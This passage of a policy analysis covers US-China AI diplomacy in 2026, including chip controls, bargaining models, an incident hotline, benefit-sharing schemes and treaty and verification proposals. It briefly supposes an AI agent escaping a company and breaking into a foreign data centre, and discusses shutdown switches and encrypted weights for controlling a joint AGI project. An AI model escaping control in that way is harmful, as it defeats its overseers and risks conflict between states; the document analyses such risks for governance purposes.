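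The American lead also affects whether the two countries talk at all. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would build its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Bostrom wanted countries to agree before anyone knew who would win, whereas Bessent sees the lead as what makes an agreement worth having. Rules made this way might last only as long as the lead, because if China caught up, it would have good reason to renegotiate terms it had little part in writing.

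### Chips for sale and chips for rent

The most advanced Nvidia AI chip that China can buy, with a licence, is the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's second tier. Chinese companies have also been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule restricting this took effect on 16 November, the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

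In the earlier worked example of the bargaining model, the declining state needed 39% of every later prize to stay at peace. It could enforce none of this, because its rival's chance of winning a war was about to reach 0.95. If access to chips kept that chance down to 0.7, war would be worth 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2 a period to the declining state, so its rival would have to leave it at least 20% to avoid a fight. Only the remaining 19 percentage points would depend on the rival's promise.

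By this reasoning, selling chips to a rival guarantees its share much more firmly than renting them out. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working after relations worsen, at least until it wears out or becomes obsolete, whereas the owner of a foreign data centre can end a rental contract as soon as Washington requires it. The November rule shows this difference in practice.

American officials could fairly reply that the model assumes China is the one in decline. If American chip sales helped China overtake the United States, Washington would have contributed to its own decline and would be the side that needed a guarantee. Trump put the point more simply in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

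The controls may now provide less leverage, though. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply. NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that Trump said on 20 November he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but conceded that China would then make its own. Threatening to cut off H200s has little effect if China hardly wants them. Better chips might still interest Beijing, but it would have to consider whether to depend again on a supplier that had just cut off its access to rented chips.

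Beijing has reason to be wary, because a scandal can change the terms the American government offers. The recent change had at least as much to do with American politics as with anything China had done in AI. It followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an affair with a woman whom American intelligence believes to be a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "a smear", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised American security or company secrets. Trump's cabinet was already divided between the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling American chips to China, and Bessent, who took a harder line.

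China also has leverage through its mineral exports. It restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and shipments remain far below their earlier level. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export controls give China a way to punish a broken promise without going to war, an option the declining state lacked in the worked example. But they work only while American industry needs Chinese minerals, and the United States has as much reason to find other suppliers as China has to make its own chips.

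### One agreement under two names

The United States and China published nearly identical accounts of what they agreed on AI in September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, meet next by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists it as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the seventh of eight items.

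Their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent reported an understanding on military uses of AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

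| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| AI safety after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", without details | More communication and coordination |
| Military decisions | Humans involved in any major operation | Not mentioned |
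| Chips | Only older ones for China | Not mentioned |

The dispute over the name is probably harmless. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed. The gaps in the lower rows matter more, because a government can hardly accuse another of breaking a promise the other never acknowledged.

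Trump's position also changed considerably in two months. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". By November he was saying that the technology "may be too super". NPR notes that he was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages changed his mind, that would support the models in which restraint becomes more attractive as leaders take the shared danger more seriously. But in the same November press conference he repeated that the winner of the race would win everything, and a leader who believes both things could easily go back to racing.

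### What a warning is worth

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

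Before the September summit, Bessent had said that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A hotline would be useful for both. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American data centre, officials in Washington might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

But a government behind a deliberate attack would give the same explanation. Suppose American officials think it equally likely that the attack was deliberate or an accident. If Beijing would call to deny responsibility in either case, the call should not change their estimate. Now suppose Beijing could also hand over convincing records of what the agent did after 90% of real accidents, but could fake such records after only 10% of deliberate attacks. Once the Americans have seen such records, they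 should put the chance that the attack was deliberate at 10%.

The exchange of testing practice might be more useful than the hotline, because officials who know how the other side tests and monitors its models can more easily recognise a forged record. It would also help if the two sides agreed beforehand on what each must hand over, and how quickly. In September the White House had not specified how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would justify using it, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

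A government may also decide not to call about an accident, because it would have to admit that it has lost control of a system and perhaps reveal how capable the system is. It may also refuse to answer a call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which might make another refusal less likely.

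### Safer racing

Warnings and testing methods are easy to agree on because the leading country gives up almost nothing by agreeing to them. An accident could hurt both countries, so each gains if the other tests its models properly. Neither government's published account includes a limit on AI development, a plan for dividing the gains from it or a right to buy chips. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage.

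Such an arrangement could perversely make it harder for countries to agree to hold back, because racing would be less dangerous and so more tempting. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, with a prize of 10, two countries could agree to hold back if the loser was guaranteed more than 25% of the prize. If better testing halved the danger that racing adds, the loser would need more than 37.5%.

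Suppose the loser is guaranteed 30%. Before the improvement, two countries that trusted each other would hold back and expect 5 each. Afterwards, they would race and expect 4.5 each. Safety cooperation would have left both worse off by making the race look safe enough to run. If they were going to race anyway, though, the improvement would help, raising what each expects from 4 to 4.5.

It could also have the opposite effect. Leaders who compared test results might discover that the danger was greater than they had thought, and would then need less of a guarantee to hold back. However, the two countries plan to exchange methods rather than results, and a government can describe how it tests a model without revealing what it found.

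Limits on AI would raise the question of fairness much more sharply. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times added that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. A country that is behind doesn't want a treaty that keeps it there, which was also Katō Kanji's objection to naval limits.

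Beijing could say the same about computing power. If the United States has three units and China has one, a freeze would fix China's share at a quarter. An equal ceiling of four units would let China quadruple its computing power while the United States could add only a third. Both rules treat the two countries alike in some way, but a freeze would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling would let China close it. Trump has said that he means to keep the lead, so he would presumably reject an equal ceiling. China's position on nuclear weapons suggests that it would reject a freeze.

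### A human in the decision

On 20 November, Bessent described the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting to CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving superintelligence, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, while the second covers only major operations and leaves each side to judge what counts as major. An attacker might not count a cyberattack that disabled a rival's data centres. Human involvement can also be minimal. An officer could approve one target every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, and a government could claim that a human had decided on each of them.

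Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping to the understanding. An inspector can count missiles, but software that requires an officer's approval can look the same from outside as software that doesn't, and a government could switch the requirement off in a crisis. The understanding would have to depend on each side's own interest in keeping it. That interest is fairly strong for nuclear weapons, where a machine's error could destroy both countries, and Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. The interest is weaker in a fast drone battle, where waiting for a human could mean losing.

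Even so, the understanding is relevant to the danger of automated launch systems such as the Soviet "dead hand", which Russia inherited. Putin was also in Shenzhen, but Bessent described the understanding as one between Trump and Xi.

### What the two sides mean by fairness

Both governments now officially use the language of fairness. In May they agreed to build a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In September the phrase became "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the White House put "fair and reciprocal" in the title of *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xi used the September wording again in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had instead used the phrase "balance and reciprocity".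 The difference may only reflect a speechwriter's preference, but he also complained about the American trade deficit, which is the kind of unfairness American officials usually have in mind.

After the May summit, a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima reported that Trump wanted China to open its market to American business, while Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington would not impede China's rise. Chip controls are compatible with Trump's aim but directly contrary to Xi's, so the two governments can agree to the same wording on fairness and still accuse each other of violating it.

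The United States and China have settled a question of fair shares in trade, where the stakes are modest. They agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, which resembles the even split that people tend to choose in experiments. But China sells far more to the United States than it buys, so the same sum covers a smaller proportion of its exports. The negotiators could call the deal fair because they counted dollars rather than percentages, and nobody had a strong reason to object. Agreeing on a measure for AI would be much harder, because the two sides would have to choose between equal computing power, equal income per person and equal security.

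### Countries outside the room

Governments other than those of the United States and China have had little part in decisions that affect them. A country that hosts data centres may lose its Chinese customers under the November rule. Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, a small state with cheap electricity could no longer expect the United States and China to compete to build there, and China might be the only bidder.

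The policy would also be awkward at home. In the November midterm elections, voters of both parties opposed unlimited data centre construction, and Trump urged communities to make the companies pay rather than turn them away. If local voters block data centres in the United States while the president blocks them abroad, American companies will have trouble expanding. Foreign governments might reasonably wait to see whether the ban survives.

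Two efforts would give more countries a say. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments. These could provide information and a place to complain, which would partly answer the objection that a state had no part in setting the terms. But they would have no computing power to distribute unless a country supplied it. The International Seabed Authority was in a similar position when poor countries controlled the votes but depended on rich countries for ships.

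### Complaints without threats of war

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip restrictions, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute. The countermeasures under discussion are economic, such as renewed controls on minerals. Nothing in these exchanges suggests that either government is preparing to fight over AI. Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, with a hug, two days after the US Commerce Department issued its rule.

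Polite summits are weak evidence about secret plans, because a government that intended to sabotage its rival's data centres would not announce it. But a threat of sabotage, as in the MAIM proposal, can deter a rival from bidding for dominance only if the rival knows about it. Beijing has made no such threat in public, which suggests that it is not relying on one at present, although it could have delivered a warning in private.

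The American oil embargo of 1941 similarly cut Japan off from something it could not easily replace, but Japan grew weaker with every month it waited. China, by contrast, makes chips, though inferior ones, and expects to make better ones. It also has nuclear weapons to protect it from invasion. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks China's aim at the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", which is what a government would do if it expected its position to improve with time.

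Trump seems to think that time is on his side as well. If both governments believe this, neither has a motive for preventive war, but neither is in a hurry to offer guarantees. The present calm may therefore depend on a disagreement about the future that events will eventually settle. It also depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

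Xi's sharpest warning in Shenzhen was about Taiwan. He told the United States to do the right thing and avoid "major disruptions" to relations. Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips that a war there would look like a war over AI, even if Beijing fought it for much older reasons. Because Beijing has those older reasons, its threats over Taiwan are poor evidence that it would fight for a larger share of AI. A change in how it talks about waiting for its own advanced chips would be better evidence. If China's leaders concluded that superintelligence would arrive before those chips did, they would be much closer to Japan's position in 1941 than they are now.

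## Proposals for sharing gains and control

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a plan for dividing the gains from AI, but researchers have designed several. These range from the simplest, in which companies would promise to give away part of their profits, to the most ambitious, in which a group of governments would build AGI together. A plan can prevent conflict only if each state that could wreck the transition expects to get more by accepting it than by refusing. Some of those states will want a say in how AI is controlled as well as money. The hardest requirement to meet is that whoever is sharing the gains must continue to do so once it no longer needs anyone's consent.

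### A pledge on future profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a legally binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The payments would work like an income tax, with brackets tied to world output. In the preliminary version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

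If world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level, a company that earns 1% of it makes $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $1,080 billion, which comes to $10.8 billion, or about $1.30 for each person alive. The payments rise steeply for larger companies:

| Profits as a share of world output | Payment as a share of profits | Payment as a share of world output |
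|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 44% | 22% |

China has about 17% of the world's people. If an American company earned 10% of world output and its payment were split equally among everyone alive, people in China would receive about 3% of its profits. That is far more than the 0.04% that seemed enough when war would forfeit all the growth, but far less than the 25% that many people hold out for in experiments. The payment also would not address the concerns of a government that mainly feared American military dominance.

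The recipients would get money but no say in decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues do not specify who would distribute the money, but they want the distributors to be effective, accountable, acceptable to the companies and seen by the public as legitimate.

The clause's main attraction is that signing early costs little. In one example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. American courts judge a company's promise by what it seemed likely to cost when it was made, so O'Keefe and colleagues think shareholders could not easily overturn it. They compare the promise with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The argument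 weakens as the windfall becomes more likely, since at a 10% chance the same promise would have an expected cost of $6.5 billion.

Many people would rather governments taxed the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but it needs a political majority, and most taxes don't send money abroad. A company can sign a commitment now to share its profits with people in any country. However, that commitment doesn't bind the government that regulates the company, and rival states have most reason to fear that government.

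### Sharing more than money

Governments have more to offer than companies do. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds. It also describes three motives for sharing, which are to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries develop and regulate AI for themselves, and to win leading states allies, customers and support for safety rules.

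Giving a country its own chips is the firmest guarantee of its share, but also makes it a stronger competitor. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology with a lagging state leads it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Access to finished systems is safer for the provider, which can limit what users do and cut them off, but that control also makes access a poor guarantee. A country that had come to rely on shared AI could be more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew it.

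Some sharing happens without any agreement. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those that somebody deliberately shares. In January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, although ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. But this spread left out the nuclear powers with the most reason to fear American AI, since the developers of all three products excluded China, Russia and North Korea, according to Dennis and colleagues.

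Official programmes don't fill this gap. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million to help low- and middle-income countries buy American AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer its competitors restricted benefits to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be politically harder than helping poor countries. The offer might also come too late, since rivals need the reassurance before the United States becomes dominant.

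To give more countries a say, Dennis and colleagues recommend a dedicated forum on benefit sharing, which the United Nations could host, and more representation for poorer countries in AI governance generally. The forum would let states argue about the terms before the leader in AI announced them, but it would not give them a vote on how much the leader shared.

### What people without leverage are owed

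Under bargaining theory, a leader has no reason to share gains with a state that cannot harm it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer moral reasons to do so in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They begin with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in seventeenth-century London, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations. The forceps could have saved mothers and babies who died in that time. In 1959 Volvo developed the modern seat belt and let every other carmaker copy it for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 300,000 lives in the United States alone.

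Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. People may need it to enjoy their human rights. Sharing it can do enormous good for a small sacrifice. It is unfair that someone's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born. Inventors rely on knowledge and labour from all over the world. And those who profit from an unjust global economy have a duty to help put it right.

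These arguments support sharing very different amounts. The human rights argument applies only until people's basic needs are met. The shared knowledge argument implies that everybody who contributed should get something back, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people may disagree about how much. A voter could agree with all five arguments and still think 1% was plenty. The paper also sets aside whether people have a right to a say in how the technology is governed, and it doesn't provide a plan for delivering the benefits.

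It therefore bears on peace only indirectly. Voters who believed they owed the rest of the world a share might keep their government paying. But even the fair-minded players in Kertzer and Rathbun's experiment became much less generous once they were strong, so the belief seems more likely to protect a small payment than a large one.

### Shares in the company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The companies would follow rules set by their host government, most likely the United States, which would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. A single foreign country might be able to own up to 20%. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" because foreigners can already buy shares in several of the companies. He doesn't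 claim to be very confident in the model.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. It would be 0.96 for an AGI project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people. Both figures are extremely high, and he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model.

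If the market already expects a windfall, the share price will reflect it, so a government that buys 20% of the company pays a fair price for its share of the gains. The purchase still works as insurance, because the shares pay most if American AI succeeds and the buyer's own programme falls behind.

Shared ownership would make sabotage less attractive, which is probably the proposal's greatest benefit for peace. If a 20% shareholder launched an attack that destroyed $100 billion of the company's value, it would lose $20 billion and the other owners would lose $80 billion. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the attack would be worthwhile only if the attacker gave a weight of at least a third to being worse off than others, compared with just over 0.05 for the cheap cyberattack described earlier.

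Owning shares in American AGI companies doesn't remove a rival country's motive to race. Bostrom accepts that a rival might build its own AGI even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them, because the United States could still refuse to sell it the most capable systems. He expects shares to reduce the rival's urgency only slightly, unless it became clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

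Shareholders would get votes, but perhaps not many. Bostrom suggests having different classes of share, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. If a company issued 900, 90 and 10 of these respectively, a foreign state with 200 of the single-vote shares would get 20% of the profits but 1.7% of the votes, while the owners of the ten shares in the top class would have 85% of the votes. Bostrom would let countries buy shares with more votes if they accepted a framework for responsible AI, so a government could gain influence over the company by accepting some limits on its own actions.

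### A satellite network as a model

A group of governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

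Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to negotiate new ones later. The new agreements capped its vote at 40% from 1973.

This is encouraging evidence that a leading country will give up control on schedule. But when the United States signed, everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to accept the same terms if it expects its dominance in AGI to grow.

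Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. They would divide ownership, and most of the votes, as follows:

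| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. It would get part of the 10%, limited access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

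The treaty would divide half of the 10% equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project in return for giving up its own frontier models. China would be unlikely to prefer that to racing, unless it thought it was sure to lose or that the race would end in disaster. It could instead join the project and buy up to 23%. But the founders would still hold 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so they could outvote China on everything, as Stalin expected to be outvoted under the Baruch plan.

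The plan offers much more to America's allies. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would also need the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought suggests the allies could win these terms by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or supply it to China.

### When the leader no longer needs consent

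*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats credible benefit sharing as an unsolved problem. The research agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI. Forethought likewise leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that gained a decisive strategic advantage. A sceptic might conclude that no technical device can bind such a state, since it could use its superior AI to defeat the device.

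Promises can also weaken long before that. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite a report that it planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors. Governments have a mixed record too. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

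One proposal is to give foreigners shares in the leading AI company before power shifts. To keep the gains for itself, the leading country would then have to seize their property, which is harder than refusing to make a new payment. Bostrom points out that powerful people in that country would own shares too, and would resist anything that weakened property rights. But Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Beijing knows that foreign assets can be frozen in a conflict. The leading country could also reduce the shares' value without seizing them, by moving the valuable work to a new company.

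Another proposal is to share the hardware. Bostrom would put many of the company's data centres abroad, where the host countries could seize them if the United States broke its word. Forethought would put half of the joint project's computing power outside the United States. If computing power doubled every year, losing half of it would set the Americans back by one year. The prospect of that delay could strongly deter them from breaking the agreement during a close race, but only weakly once the race was over.

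Forethought also proposes to divide control of the AI itself. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. A model probably has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controlled the data centre might then be able to copy it.

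The switches also create a risk of wrongful shutdowns. If each of nine governments could shut everything down alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for blackmail, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown within ten years would be about 60%. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce this risk but weaken the threat. Only the founders would have switches, so China would have to trust America's allies to use them on its behalf.

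These safeguards might not need to be permanent. If the other countries used their access to build strong defences while the switches still worked, the leader might never be able to ignore them. States without such protection would have to rely on the leader's generosity. Even if a tiny gift from a very rich leader could meet most of their needs, Bostrom doubts that the prospect seems real enough to comfort a government today.

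### Objections to sharing

The most serious objection is that sharing AI could help more people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers keep the models on their own computers and let others use them under supervision, with limits on dangerous requests. Leaders could also share money and medicines rather than models. These are good answers for most countries, but they leave recipients dependent on the leaders. Some of the capabilities a state would want for its own defense are also the ones leaders have most reason to withhold.

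Sharing might also reward threats. If the states most able to wreck the transition get the best terms, others will want the same power. One remedy is to set shares by a rule that ignores threats. Under Forethought's formula, Bangladesh would get slightly more than Russia, at a little over 0.1% each, and a country that attacked a member would lose its share. But 0.1% may not be enough to satisfy Russia. Security guarantees are probably a better offer to a dangerous state than extra money, because they address its fear of attack and are worth less to a state that is only trying to extort money.

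Payments could help repressive governments stay in power, and AI could help them monitor their citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that human rights limit how anyone may use the technology, and that states should restrict uses such as mass surveillance by authoritarian governments. A treaty could share AI for health and education but not for policing. But a government that relies on repression will value this offer less than one without restrictions, and its consent may be necessary to prevent a war. Its citizens could still be better off with a deal that kept it in power than with a nuclear war.

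A government might also keep the money and give its citizens nothing. Dennis and colleagues discuss paying cash directly to people, but note that governments may object to outsiders deciding who gets what in their countries. Bostrom suggests that charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. Both ideas would help citizens but might not satisfy the officials who control the weapons. A treaty could pay part of each country's share to its government and the rest directly to its people, but a government that feared its own citizens might see the independence this gave them as a drawback.

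## Proposals for restraint, verification and deterrence

A share of the gains is worth little to a government that expects its rival to lose control of superintelligence, or to grow strong enough to cancel the payments. Some researchers therefore want to restrain the technology. They disagree on whether governments should do this by treaty or by threatening to sabotage any country that develops it too far. Two plans from RAND use neither approach.

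### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a possible treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Their main aim is to prevent human extinction, but they point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so a government could support it for any one of these reasons.

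Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. The draft therefore sets cautious limits on the total number of calculations in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

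The proposed limit on training would prevent anyone from training another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is optimistic, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone who cheated but stayed within the chip limit would therefore make slow progress.

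Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the treaty begins would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general AI, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think their plan would fail without it.

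Other proposals set different limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from 2023, called for a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares three plans. One would reserve models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint international laboratory, another puts the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the third relies on a judgement of "tolerable" risk. The tenfold difference between the two numerical limits equals only about two years of algorithmic progress, so who has the power to change the threshold later probably matters more than where it starts.

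### What two countries can settle

The United States and China could agree on some of the rules by themselves, but they would need help to make others work:

| What states must agree on | What the US and China could settle | Whose help they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous step | A shared definition | Any other state close to building frontier AI |
| Compute thresholds | Limits on their own projects | States that could host larger training runs |
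| Licensing | Which runs and methods each will approve | States where their companies have data centres |
| Incident reporting | What to report, and how fast | States that an escaped system might affect |
| Inspection | Access to their own data centres | Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Response to cheating | What each will do if the other cheats | Suppliers who can cut off a third country |

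An agreement first has to define what AI development it prohibits, because its other rules depend on that definition. MIRI's draft would stop development before AI could automate AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set the limit later, at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing their successors. A laboratory where AI did 95% of the research and people approved each result would have crossed the first limit but arguably not the second. If Washington used one definition and Beijing the other, each could sincerely accuse the other of cheating or of inventing an excuse for an attack.

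A deal between two countries would also work only for a while. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a joint halt without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

To stop that, the two governments would have to control the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory, and Japan supplies many of the materials and tools. Inspectors would need these suppliers' sales records to work out how many chips exist. A cheat could keep buying if any of the main suppliers were willing to sell.

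These countries could ask for a lot in return. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are at first the only members of the council that governs the treaty, but states with special leverage over AI may join later. A supplier would be wise to demand a seat before handing over its records. Taiwan's participation would be difficult to arrange because Beijing would not sign a treaty that recognised Taiwan as a state. Taiwan might have to take part under another name, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

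Punishing a small country that cheats is fairly straightforward. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows members to disrupt a project if those fail. If the United States or China cheats, only the other is strong enough to punish it, and the most believable punishment is to start racing again, which would end the treaty.

### What inspectors can check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the inspectors' job into two parts. They must check that the computing a state declares is what the state claims it is, and that the state has no large undeclared data centres. The paper describes six layers of verification, which differ greatly in how soon states could use them:

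| Layer | How it works | State of readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work | Basic versions common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | Needs development |
| Sensors | Meters compare power use with declared work, and trusted computers repeat some of it | Needs development |
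| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon |
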